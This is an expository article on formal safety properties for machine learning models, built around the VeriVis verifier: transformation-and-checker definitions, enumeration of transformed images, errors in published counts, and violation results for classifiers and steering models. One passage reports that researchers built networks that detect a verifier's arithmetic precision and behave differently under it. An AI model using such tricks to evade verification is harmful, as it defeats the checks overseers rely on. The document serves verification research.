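# Specifying machine learning safety properties with input transformations and output checkers

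## Stating a safety property as a transformation and a checker

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. It is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as the label "stop sign" or a steering angle. Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy, the share of labelled test inputs for which the output is right. Because accuracy is an average, it doesn't guarantee that the model will be right about a particular photograph when the camera tilts by a degree or the sun goes behind a cloud. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs, can provide that kind of guarantee, but someone must first write down exactly what to prove. That statement is a specification, and a specification of one aspect of a program's behaviour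 is a property.

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed a general form for safety properties. Each property consists of a transformation, which defines the changes an input may undergo, such as any rotation of up to two degrees, and a checker, which is a test the output must pass after every one of those changes. The property refers only to inputs and outputs, so the same property applies to a network with thousands of neurons and to a commercial image-recognition service whose workings the tester cannot see.

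### Why the rules are partial

For some programs, a complete specification is short. A sorting routine is correct if its output is in ascending order and contains exactly the items of the input. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes logical formulas that specify sorting and finding the largest of several numbers for neural networks, and gives a tiny network that computes the larger of two numbers exactly. These tasks don't require machine learning, and we lack such formulas for the tasks that do. Bollig observes that it is extremely hard to state when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably have no use for the network. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, argue more generally that developers turn to machine learning because they cannot state clear requirements.

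Correct driving is hard to specify in full because the specification would have to cover every road, every kind of weather and everything other people might do. Pei and colleagues argue that writing it would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver. Also, on most stretches of road, many slightly different steering angles are safe, so there is no single right output to specify.

A partial rule is much easier to write. For example, the correct steering angle for this stretch of road should not change much when the light changes. Pei and colleagues give similar rules for other systems. A speech recogniser should return the same sentence despite background noise, and a malware detector should not start classifying a malicious program as harmless after someone scrambles its code without changing what it does. In each case, the writer can say how two outputs should be related without knowing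 what either output should be.

### The definitions

The model is a function f: X → Y, where X is the set of inputs and Y is the set of outputs. Y is a set of labels for a classifier and a range of numbers for a model that steers a car. A transformation T(x; c) changes the input x by an amount set by the parameter c, such as an angle. The parameter space C is the set of values of c that the property covers, for example every angle from −2 to 2 degrees. The checker P returns true or false. Pei and colleagues then define two kinds of safety.

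- The model f is *locally safe* at x if, for all c in C, P(f(T(x; c))) is true.
- The model f is *globally safe* if it is locally safe at every x in X.

Local safety covers one photograph and every version of it that the transformation can produce. Global safety extends this to every photograph the model could ever receive, and is generally far harder to achieve.

There is a gap in this notation. P receives a single argument, the output for the transformed input. That is enough for a rule such as "the steering angle never exceeds 30 degrees". It is not enough for "the steering angle stays close to what it was", because P then needs f(x) as well. Most useful rules are of this comparing kind, and so are both of the properties that Pei and colleagues go on to define: top-k safety, under which the first label for the transformed picture must be among the first k labels for the original, and tolerance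 safety, under which a numerical output may move by at most t. They write f(x) into those two formulas directly, so the gap lies in the general definition and does no harm to their experiments. The repaired condition for local safety is:

for all c in C, P(x, c, f(x), f(T(x; c))) is true.

The checker now takes four arguments. It needs c when the output should change with the input. For example, if a picture shifts ten pixels to the left, a box marking a pedestrian in it should shift ten pixels to the left too. It needs x when the comparison is with something recorded about the original input, such as a human-assigned label. The one-argument version is the special case where P ignores the other three. A violation is a pair, a reference input x and a parameter value c, for which the checker returns false.

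### Adversarial robustness as a special case

The property that researchers have studied most fits the same form. An adversarial example is an input that differs very slightly from an ordinary one, often too slightly for a person to notice, and that nevertheless makes the model return a different label. A model is adversarially robust at x if no such example exists within some small distance. To express this, let c be a list of numbers as long as the input itself, one for each pixel value, and let the transformation add them:

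T(x; c) = x + c, where the size of c is at most ε.

The checker returns true if f(x + c) and f(x) are the same label. "Size" can mean the largest change to any one pixel value, the number of values that change, or one of several other measures, and each choice gives a different C.

Rotation and perturbation have the same form, but a rotation has one parameter, while a perturbation of a 299 by 299 colour image has 268,203. For this reason, Pei and colleagues set perturbations aside and focused on changes that a camera might encounter in the real world. A model that is robust to small perturbations may not be robust to rotation, because turning an image by two degrees can change many pixels by large amounts and put the image well outside the region that a small ε covers.

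Much of the verification literature states properties slightly differently, as a condition on the input and a condition on the output. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states robustness this way. The input condition is that x lies within ε of a reference input, and the output condition is that the label the network gave the reference input scores higher than every other label. That label comes from a single run of the network and appears in the property as a constant. This works for local safety because the reference input is fixed. A global property has no fixed reference input, so its formula has to include two runs of f.

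### A worked example

For example, suppose a traffic sign classifier has three labels and is given a photograph x of a stop sign. The transformation adds c to the brightness of every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the parameter space for c is {−20, −10, 0, 10, 20}. The checker returns true if the classifier's top label is the same for the transformed photograph as for the original. The scores below are invented.

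| Offset c | Stop | Yield | Speed limit | Top label | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.13 | Yield | false |
| −10 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 | Stop | true |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Stop | true |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.13 | Stop | true |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.18 | Stop | true |

The model is not locally safe at x, and the pair (x, −20) is the violation. The pair would not violate top-2 safety, since "yield" ranked second on the original photograph. Anyone can confirm the violation by darkening the photograph by 20 and running the model again.

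Suppose a tester had tried only −10, 0 and 10. All three pass, so the tester would have missed the violation. Testing some of the values in C can reveal violations but can't rule them out, because a proof has to cover every value. C has only five values here, so running all five is a proof. If the property covered every whole number from −20 to 20, the same five runs would test only about an eighth of the 41 cases.

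When C is too large to check value by value, a verifier has to reason about many values at once. Suppose C is the whole interval from −10 to 20, including fractions, and the model returns "stop" for every value in it. The verifier calculates bounds on the scores that hold over the entire interval. To make the calculation feasible, it uses an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every case that can occur and some that cannot, so the bounds are looser than necessary. Suppose it finds that "stop" scores at least 0.40 and every other label scores at most 0.45. These bounds do not rule out a violation, even though none exists, so the verifier returns "unknown". It can then split the interval at 5 and calculate bounds for each half separately. The proof is complete if "stop" scores at least 0.50 and every other label at most 0.38 on the darker half, and the corresponding bounds on the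 brighter half are 0.54 and 0.30. Ren and colleagues describe this divide-and-conquer strategy, called branch and bound, as the backbone of several advanced tools, which often split on the behaviour of individual neurons instead of on the input.

A verifier is sound if it never calls an unsafe case safe, and complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. The bounding method without the splitting step is sound but incomplete. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that an ordinary search for violations becomes complete but unsound if it returns "true" whenever it finds none. The field's annual competition penalizes wrong results but not inconclusive ones. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof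 or a genuine violation, received nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong result. When tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to produce an input that exhibited it.

### Comparing with the earlier answer or with the truth

The checker in the example compares the model's output on the original photograph with its outputs on the altered copies, so it doesn't test whether the labels are correct. If a second model labels the same photograph "yield" at all five brightness settings, the checker returns true every time and the model is locally safe at x by the definition, even though every label is wrong. Conversely, a model that mislabels the original but labels a darker copy correctly violates the property.

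Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three comparisons. The output for the transformed input can be compared with the model's output for the original, the true label of the original, or the true label of the transformed input. The three agree if the model's output for the original is correct and the transformation does not change the true label. Neither condition holds in general, and on a simple class of learning problems they found that the choice of comparison sometimes led to significantly different measures of robustness. They recommend the true label of the transformed input, since only that comparison guarantees that a violation is a mistake. But labels for altered inputs usually do not exist, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes. Labels for the originals often do, and the repaired checker can use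 them because it receives x. Comparison with the model's own output needs no labels, which explains its popularity.

A small case from Hu and colleagues shows the two kinds of checker parting ways. They took three photographs of cars, made six copies with altered brightness, and ran ResNet50, a well-known image classifier. It was right on one original in three and on two copies in six, so its accuracy had not dropped and it met the requirement on correctness. But it kept its original label on only five of the six copies, against three out of three for the copies with the slightest changes, and so it failed the requirement on consistency. The one label that changed had gone from one wrong answer to another. (Both requirements concern averages over many pictures, a weaker demand than local safety.)

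The range C should exclude transformations strong enough to hide the car, because a changed label is then not a fault. In the same study, Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 people original and altered pictures for a fifth of a second each, and set the limit at the degree of visual change where human performance fell significantly. This gives a reason for the range beyond the verifier's convenience, but only for the task and kind of picture tested.

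### What "safety" means here

In formal methods, "safety" has a more modest meaning than the everyday one of not hurting people. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divided the properties of programs into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Later work made the idea exact. As *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2008) explains, the "bad thing" in a safety property must be detectable in finite time, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. A violation in the scheme of Pei and colleagues meets both conditions, because two runs of the model are enough to show it and further runs cannot undo it. "The model is right on 99 per cent of roads" is a different sort of statement, since no single mistake refutes it.

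The ideas behind this scheme are older. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), Lamport traces the notion of safety to Robert Floyd, who in 1967 proved statements of the form "if this condition holds when the program starts, that condition holds if it stops". Two years later, Tony Hoare turned these preconditions and postconditions into a logic. In the scheme of Pei and colleagues, the set of transformed inputs is the precondition and the checker is the postcondition. The idea of comparing two outputs when neither is known to be right comes from software testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) considers a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. It is hard to check that a route is the shortest, but if every link works in both directions, swapping the start and finish must give a route of the same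 length. Testers now call such a rule a metamorphic relation. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a relation among two or more inputs and their outputs, and the repaired checker is the case with two inputs, x and T(x; c). Security researchers came to compare runs from a different problem. They needed two runs of a system to detect a violation of the rule that secret commands must not affect what outsiders see. Clarkson and Schneider called requirements on whole sets of runs hyperproperties, and the multi-run properties in today's verification literature derive from them.

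A model can satisfy a safety property in this sense and still be dangerous to deploy. For example, a model that returned "stop sign" for every picture would pass every same-label check. Even a well-chosen property doesn't guarantee safety by itself, because safety also depends on the environment. Requirements engineers write this as D, S ⊨ R, meaning that the specification S secures the real requirement R only together with assumptions D about the world. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a car that detects a pedestrian crossing and brakes correctly, which keeps people safe as long as the crossing is visible. If snow covers the crossing, the car can meet the specification but fail the requirement.

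The written property may also differ from the intended one. Amster and Baker (2026), in *claimcheck*, warn that a proof of something narrower than the author asked for is worthless but still passes every check, a risk that grows as language models write more of the specifications. Their remedy is to have one model translate the formal text back into English, without access to the original request, and another judge whether the translation and the request mean the same thing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) identifies an earlier problem, which is that safety requirements for systems that learn rarely start out as complete formal specifications.

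Finally, a proof may not apply exactly to the model running in the car. A proof normally treats f as a function on exact real numbers, but a computer rounds, so the order of operations can change the result. In a common number format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. Szász and colleagues exploited this by building networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in a chosen environment. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to the attack, including those that are sound for networks computed in exact arithmetic.

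## Image classifiers: trying every distinct transformed image

Pei and colleagues wrote VeriVis, a program that checks local safety for models that take images as input. Given a model, a photograph, a transformation and a range, it generates every distinct image that the transformation can make from the photograph over that range and runs the model on each one. The traffic sign example used the same method, with five runs for five brightness settings. VeriVis extends the method to ranges that contain infinitely many values and needs only the model's outputs.

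### Top-k safety

Let f(x, k) be the set of the k labels that a classifier scores highest for x. The model is top-k safe at x if:

for all c in C, f(T(x; c), 1) ⊆ f(x, k).

Top-1 safety (k = 1) requires that the first label never change, while top-5 safety (k = 5) allows it to change to any of the four runners-up for the original photograph. For example, ResNet-50 ranked the labels for one photograph as Eskimo dog, Siberian husky, malamute, Norwegian elkhound and Pembroke, a breed of corgi. After a change of contrast, ResNet-50's first label was Cardigan, the other breed of corgi, which violates both top-1 and top-5 safety. A change to Siberian husky would have violated only top-1 safety.

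The extra labels come from the model's own ranking, so they may have little in common with the first. Another network, VGG-16, ranked a photograph as pomegranate, bell pepper, acorn squash, pizza and trifle. A switch from pomegranate to pizza would therefore satisfy top-5 safety. (The actual switch, after a change of brightness, was to starfish.)

Pei and colleagues used k = 1 for their main results. When they raised k to 2 for one network, the number of violations dropped sharply, and raising it further made less difference. Setting k = 1 is especially strict for the commercial services, which return general and specific labels together. For example, Google's service labelled one picture "spider", "arachnid" and "invertebrate". Switching between "spider" and "arachnid" would count as a violation even though both labels are correct.

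### Why a finite list is enough

There are infinitely many angles between −2 and 2 degrees, but a digital image has whole-number pixel positions and whole-number values from 0 to 255 in each colour channel. Two angles that differ by a millionth of a degree will therefore nearly always give the same image after rounding. VeriVis looks for a finite list of critical parameter values, such that any value between two neighbours on the list gives the same image as one of them. Running the model once for each value on the list then covers the whole range.

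The list also has to be short. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 256⁷⁸⁴ forms, far too many to try. Most realistic transformations reach only a tiny share of them, because each pixel of the new image depends on just a few pixels of the old one. VeriVis describes this dependence with two functions:

- The *dependent pixels* function gives the positions in the old image that determine the pixel at position (i, j) in the new one, for a given c.
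- The *dependence function* gives the new pixel's value, calculated from the values at those positions.

To change the brightness, the first function returns (i, j) and the second adds c to the pixel's value there. To rotate the image, the first returns a position further around a circle and the second copies the value there. To blur the image, the first returns a small square of pixels and the second averages their values.

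For each pixel, the algorithm finds a value of c that produces each position the first function can return as c varies. It does the same for each value the second function can return. It then keeps the values of c within the allowed range, merges them and sorts them. The resulting list depends on the transformation, the range and the image size, and the same list can be used for every model.

### Counting the images

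For brightness, only whole-number offsets matter, because adding 10.3 and rounding gives the same image as adding 10. The full range from −255 to 255 contains 511 offsets, however large the image is.

Occlusion covers part of the image with a mask of fixed size and content. A mask of w by h pixels fits in (W − w + 1)(H − h + 1) positions on an image of W by H pixels. Pei and colleagues list 33,856 positions for an image 224 pixels square. That is 184², which corresponds to a mask 41 pixels square.

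As an image rotates about its centre, each pixel moves along a circle, and its rounded position changes only when it crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. Each crossing gives a critical angle. During a small rotation of Δ radians, a pixel at (i, j), measured from the centre, crosses about (|i| + |j|)Δ lines. In a 224-pixel image |i| and |j| each average 56, and a range of four degrees is 0.0698 radians, so a typical pixel makes 7.8 crossings and all 50,176 pixels make about 392,000. Pixels a quarter-turn apart cross their lines at the same angles, so each angle occurs at least four times, which leaves about 98,000 different angles. Pei and colleagues report 95,496, and a few further coincidences would account for the difference.

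The introduction to their paper gives 95,496 as the count for images 299 pixels square, but the table of results gives that count for 224 pixels and lists 225,552 for 299. The estimate above is about 233,000 for 299 pixels, so the table is right.

The table below gives the ranges, the number of values to try for a 224-pixel image, and an upper limit on how that number grows with n, the number of pixels. The last column gives the range of average violations per photograph across six networks. Two of the networks take 299-pixel images, which have more values to try for some transformations. Erosion and dilation replace each pixel with the darkest and brightest one nearby, respectively, and shear slants the image.

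| Transformation | Range | Values to try | Growth | Violations per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average smoothing | square of 2 to 10 pixels | 9 | n | 1.7 to 6 |
| Median smoothing | square of 2 to 10 pixels, odd sizes only | 4 | n | 1.5 to 2.7 |
| Erosion | square of 2 to 5 pixels | 4 | n | 1.3 to 2.5 |
| Dilation | square of 2 to 5 pixels | 4 | n | 1.4 to 2.8 |
| Contrast | gain of 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | constant | 3,219 to 8,596 |
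| Brightness | −100 to 100 | 200 | constant | 21.6 to 43 |
| Occlusion | any position | 33,856 | n | 1,657 to 5,254 |
| Rotation | −2 to 2 degrees | 95,496 | n² | 8,783 to 45,643 |
| Shear | −0.01 to 0.01 | 250,000 | n³ | 10 to 63,614 |
| Scale | 0.99 to 1.01 | 244,036 | n² | 369 to 47,312 |
| Translation | −10 to 10 pixels | 400 | n | 19 to 197 |
| Reflection | three kinds | 3 | constant | 1.2 to 2.1 |

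Some of these limits are higher than necessary. Pei and colleagues get n² for rotation by noting that each of n pixels can land on fewer than n other positions. Nouvel and Rémila's *Incremental and Transitive Discrete Rotations* gives a tighter limit of fewer than 8m³ critical angles in a full turn for an image of radius m. This limit grows only as n^1.5, and the published counts grow at about this rate. Going from 224 to 299 pixels a side multiplies the count by 2.36, while growth as n^1.5 would give 2.38 and growth as n² would give 3.17. The cubic limit for shear can also be lowered. A sheared pixel moves from column i to column i + jc, and since i is a whole number, only jc determines when the rounded position changes. There are therefore at most about n critical values in each of the two directions, and so about n² pairs.

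### Is the list complete?

Trying every value on a list proves a safety property only if those values produce every possible transformed image. For several of the transformations, the published argument doesn't quite show that the list is complete.

To change the contrast, VeriVis multiplies every pixel value by a gain g. Pei and colleagues use the ratios m/n as critical gains, where m and n are whole numbers up to 255. This list is complete if the program drops the fractional part after multiplying. If g takes each pixel value n to a whole number m, then m/n is at most g for every n. Used as the gain, the largest of these ratios takes every n to at least its m, and to no more than m because the ratio is no bigger than g. It therefore produces the same image as g, and it is on the list.

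If the program rounds to the nearest whole number instead, the list misses some images. For example, a gain of 0.998035 takes 255 to 254.499 and 254 to 253.501, and both round to 254. No ratio on the list turns both values into 254. The largest ratio below 1, 254/255, takes 255 to 254 and 254 to 253. Smaller ratios take 254 no higher than 253, and ratios of 1 or more leave 255 where it is. VeriVis transformed its images with the open-source library OpenCV, which, according to its code comments, rounds to the nearest whole number and then clips to the allowed range. So the contrast search probably missed some images. A complete list would contain every gain (m + ½)/n, at which some product is exactly halfway between two whole numbers, and one gain from each gap between them.

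The contrast search may also have tried some images more than once. Exactly 32,512 pairs (m, n) with m ≠ n have a ratio between 0.5 and 2, so the published count appears to include equal gains such as 2/3 and 4/6 separately.

The general algorithm can also miss images because, when many values of c send a pixel to the same place, it picks one of them at random. Suppose that, as the angle goes from 0 to 3 degrees, one pixel moves at 1 degree and another at 2 degrees, giving three different images. For the first pixel, the algorithm picks one angle below 1 degree and one above, perhaps 0.5 and 2.5. For the second, it picks one below 2 degrees and one above, perhaps 0.3 and 2.7. With these picks, it never tries the image that appears between 1 and 2 degrees.

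For rotation, Pei and colleagues calculate the crossing angles themselves, which is better but still not enough for a complete search. Nouvel and Rémila show that there are twice as many distinct rotations as crossing angles, because the result exactly at a crossing can differ from the results on both sides of it. A complete search would also try one angle between each pair of neighbouring crossings, roughly doubling the number of angles to test.

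The formula they print for these angles is wrong as well. For a pixel that moves from (i, j) to (i′, j′), it reads:

c = arccos[(ij + i′j′) / (√(i² + j²) √(i′² + j′²))].

In the formula for the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the numerator is ii′ + jj′. In the paper's example, the point (1, 0) moves to (√3/2, 1/2), a turn of 30 degrees. The correct formula gives this angle, but the printed one gives about 64 degrees. The error is probably a misprint, since the published counts fit the correct geometry.

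All these counts for rotation assume that each new pixel copies a single old one. Image software often interpolates instead, taking a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. Suppose a pixel with value 0 lies next to one with value 200, and a new pixel moves from the first to the second as the angle grows. Its value would change once with copying, but interpolation takes it through every whole number in between, so it changes 200 times, at angles that depend on the two values. The number of distinct images is still finite, but it is much larger and differs from one photograph to the next. Interpolated rotation has remained difficult to verify. The verifier in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) handles ranges of shifts and masks but can rotate, with interpolation, only by a single fixed angle. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise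 Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) avoids listing images by calculating bounds on the pixel values over a range of angles.

Pei and colleagues' count of 400 translations is too low, because whole-pixel shifts from −10 to 10 horizontally and vertically give 21 × 21 = 441.

The violations VeriVis finds are real despite these gaps, because each violation is an actual image that changes the model's answer. The gaps matter only when VeriVis finds no violation and reports that a photograph is safe.

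### What VeriVis found

Pei and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: VGG-16, VGG-19, MobileNet, Xception, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50. They also tested image-recognition services from Google, Clarifai, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, and four steering models. For each property they picked ten photographs at random, and found violations in every system.

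Some violations came from changes a person would barely notice. Over the ten photographs, about 27 per cent of the rotations within two degrees changed VGG-19's top-ranked label, and about 20 per cent changed Inception-v3's. But ten photographs are too few to rank the networks. Shear violations averaged 10 for MobileNet and 61,593 for VGG-19, and a few photographs for which a network's top two labels had nearly equal scores could produce a gap of that size.

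Each query to a commercial service cost a tenth of a cent and took between half a second and a second. At that rate, checking one photograph for rotation would have cost about $95 and taken 13 to 25 hours, so the services were tested on only seven of the twelve properties. Of the 200 brightness settings, an average of 25 changed Clarifai's first label and 100 changed Microsoft's.

Local networks were much faster. On a laptop with a graphics card, VGG-19, the slowest of the six, took 5 seconds per photograph for brightness, 12 minutes for rotation and 31 minutes for shear. Batching images made it 17.6 times as fast as processing them one by one.

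The violations also show that checking only the ends of a range can miss some. In one example, average smoothing caused violations at nearly every setting once the square was more than six pixels wide, so a test at the strongest setting would have found the problem. But the brightness settings that caused violations followed no obvious pattern. When Pei and colleagues applied smoothing, brightness changes and shifts together to MobileNet's inputs, they found more violations than the product of the separate counts.

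### How to read the headline numbers

Pei and colleagues report in their abstract that VeriVis verified local safety for an average of 31.7 per cent of the test images. For this figure, they checked one network, MobileNet, against four of the properties that take the least computation to verify, using all 100,000 images of the ImageNet test set.

| Property | Images to try | Share of photographs with no violation |
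|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | 4 | 28.5% |
| Erosion | 4 | 34.6% |
| Dilation | 4 | 31.0% |
| Reflection | 3 | 32.8% |

Each list has only three or four images, so the lists are certainly complete and these results hold despite the gaps described above. But the results don't measure how often the networks are safe under rotation or shear. Pei and colleagues report the figures alongside MobileNet's accuracy of 70.7 per cent, but they measure something different from accuracy, because a photograph with a consistently wrong label also counts as verified.

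The paper also reports that VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations as gradient-based search, which uses a network's internal calculations to find the small change that would alter its output most. The comparison covers only brightness. VeriVis tries all 200 settings and counts every violation, whereas a gradient search needs only one to show that a photograph is unsafe. A more useful measure would be how often the gradient search found no violation on photographs where one existed.

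The violations can also serve as training data. Pei and colleagues retrained VGG-16 on images that had violated the smoothing, brightness and translation properties, then tested it on ten photographs. The number of violations fell by up to 60.2 per cent, even when the retraining images came from other photographs. This is an improvement, but local safety requires no violations at all, so the model is still unsafe on any photograph where some remain.

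These networks date from 2017 or earlier, and the services have had years to change, but newer models still have the weakness. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) found that, in models that were then state of the art, shifting an image by one pixel significantly changed its internal representation for about 40 per cent of test images, though a changed representation doesn't always mean a changed label. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 kinds of image corruption, at strengths from none to total. It found a larger gap in robustness between networks and people than earlier benchmarks had shown, because those benchmarks missed some of the failures.

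*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that models that answer questions about pictures also change their answers after shifts, rotations and changes of scale. For several kinds of change, a model with 8 billion parameters switched answers at least as often as one with 2 billion. Small rotations may be less of a problem for these models' image encoders. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) found that the encoders' representations stayed similar for rotations of up to 30 degrees, although the full models often failed to recognise that one picture was a rotated copy of another.

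### When the right answer changes

Top-k safety assumes that the transformation doesn't change the correct answer, but some transformations do. A mask can cover the only object in a photograph. One of the three reflections in VeriVis flips the image both horizontally and vertically, which rotates it by 180 degrees and turns a 6 into a 9. Subtracting 100 from every pixel value to darken an image sets all values below 100 to black, which could erase most of a photograph taken at night. In such cases, the checker fails a model that correctly changes its answer and passes one that wrongly keeps it.

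*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) drew attention to models that keep their answer when they shouldn't. It showed how to alter the class-defining content of almost any image in two standard collections without changing the network's internal activity. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) then showed that the usual robustness property can make this failure more common.

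Their argument concerns perturbations of size up to ε. For any image, some smallest perturbation would lead people to label it differently. If ε is larger than the size of that perturbation, a model that is locally safe at the image must mislabel the perturbed version. If ε is smaller, the property doesn't cover larger perturbations that people would consider harmless. A single limit on size can't separate harmless perturbations from those that change the correct label. For example, Tramèr and colleagues made one version of a photograph by replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple, and another by adding faint random noise to the original. Both versions were equally far from the original by a standard measure of distance.

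They also proved that no simple distance measure will solve the problem. If a measure always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, we could label any new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled one. Designing such a measure is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier.

The researchers tested how much this matters in practice on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. A program took a digit, found a similar image of a different digit, and changed the original towards it without altering any pixel by more than 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. At least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new label for 37 per cent of the program's images and 88 per cent of the handmade ones.

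Tramèr and colleagues tested these images on a model proven to give the correct original label for 87 per cent of the test digits after any perturbation of up to 0.4. The model kept the original label on 96 per cent of the program's images but agreed with the human labels on only 63 per cent. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12 per cent of the time. The proof is correct, but the property it establishes requires the model to give the wrong label on many of these images.

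Training for robustness made the failure worse. Among the program's images that people labelled differently from the originals, an ordinary network agreed with people on 51 per cent, and the five robust models on between 8 and 27 per cent. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but models trained to resist large perturbations still did worse than the ordinary one.

A limit of 0.4 is very loose, but the same problem occurs with a much tighter one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested models on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs, with the standard limit of 8/255, about 0.03. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images. They judged that 727 of these no longer clearly showed the object named by the original label, and leaving such images out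 raised the model's score from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent. They estimate that people would classify about 90 per cent of all the attacked images correctly. The evidence is weak, since only three people labelled the images and all three belonged to the research team, but it suggests that even a standard benchmark counts some reasonable answers as errors.

The objection to VeriVis is weak for rotations of two degrees or shifts of a few pixels. Tramèr and colleagues themselves assume that small rotations and shifts leave a digit's label unchanged. The objection is much stronger for occlusion, large changes of brightness and half-turns.

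One way to set the range is by experiment, as Hu and colleagues did when they measured what people could still recognise. They limit how much the image visibly changes rather than the transformation's parameter, because the same parameter value affects different photographs differently. Brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, while brightening a pale one can hide it. For frost, the limit at which people's accuracy began to fall was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs and 0.61 on CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 (no visible loss of quality) to 1. Each limit is an average over many photographs, so it doesn't guarantee that the car is visible in any particular one. The eight transformations they studied don't include rotation or occlusion.

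The four-argument checker can handle some of the remaining cases. When a handwritten digit is rotated by 180 degrees, the checker can require 9 where the original was 6, require the answer to stay the same for 0 and 8, and skip digits that become unrecognisable. For occlusion, if someone has drawn a box around the object in the original photograph, the property can exclude every mask position that hides too much of the box.

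## Steering models: when the output is a number

A steering model returns an angle, and darkening a photograph by a single brightness level will usually shift that angle slightly. A checker that required exactly the same output would fail nearly every model. Pei and colleagues instead allow the output to move by a fixed amount t. The model is tolerance safe at x if:

for all c in C, |f(T(x; c)) − f(x)| ≤ t.

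When the output is a number rather than a label, someone must decide how much change is acceptable, and in what unit. Pei and colleagues set this limit, t, to 0.1 for steering models but gave no unit. *DeepTest* (2017), which tested models from the same driving competition, reports that steering angles in the competition's data reach at most 25 degrees in either direction, and divides every angle by 25. On that scale, 0.1 is 2.5 degrees, but if the angles were in radians, it would be 5.7 degrees.

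Violations also vary in size. Unlike a label, which either changes or doesn't, a steering angle can exceed the tolerance by a tenth of a degree or by twenty degrees.

Suppose a model outputs a steering angle from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and a tester changes the brightness of one photograph, as in the traffic sign example. The outputs below are invented. In the last column, a program converts each angle into the instruction "right" if it is above 0.20 and "straight" otherwise.

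| Offset c | Steering | Change | t = 0.1 | t = 0.05 | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.26 | 0.08 | true | false | right |
| −10 | 0.21 | 0.03 | true | true | right |
| 0 | 0.18 | 0 | true | true | straight |
| 10 | 0.17 | −0.01 | true | true | straight |
| 20 | 0.11 | −0.07 | true | false | straight |

The same five outputs pass with a tolerance of t = 0.1 but fail with t = 0.05. Reporting the largest change, 0.08, is more useful than reporting a pass or a fail, because readers can then compare it with the tolerance that suits their car.

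Darkening the image by 10 moves the steering angle by only 0.03 but changes the instruction, while brightening it by 20 moves the angle by 0.07 and leaves the instruction unchanged. A same-label checker would fail the smaller change and pass the larger one, because the original angle lies near the threshold. An ordinary classifier's label can also change after a tiny movement in its scores, since it changes whenever one score overtakes another.

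The tolerance t limits only how far each copy's output can be from the original output. Here, the outputs for the darkest and brightest copies differ by 0.15, and in general the outputs for two passing copies can differ by up to 2t.

### Violations in four steering models

Pei and colleagues ran VeriVis on Rambo, which came second in a competition run by the online school Udacity, and on three versions of Dave-2, a steering network from the chip company Nvidia. For each property, VeriVis tried every image on its list for each of ten photographs, as it did with the classifiers. Rambo takes images of 192 by 256 pixels and the Dave models take images of 100 by 100, so their lists differ in length. The table gives the average number of violations per photograph at t = 0.1 and the share of the list that violated the property.

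| Transformation | Rambo | Dave-orig | Dave-norminit | Dave-dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average smoothing | 3.6 (40%) | 2.4 (27%) | 1.6 (18%) | 1.1 (12%) |
| Median smoothing | 1.7 (43%) | 0.7 (18%) | 1.8 (45%) | 2.5 (63%) |
| Erosion | 1.4 (35%) | 2.0 (50%) | 2.3 (58%) | 1.6 (40%) |
| Dilation | 1.4 (35%) | 2.4 (60%) | 3.6 (90%) | 1.9 (48%) |
| Contrast | 11,936 (37%) | 11,294 (35%) | 18,452 (57%) | 5,769 (18%) |
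| Brightness | 90 (45%) | 36 (18%) | 79 (40%) | 56 (28%) |
| Occlusion | 65 (0.2%) | 2,531 (40%) | 540 (8%) | 1,867 (29%) |
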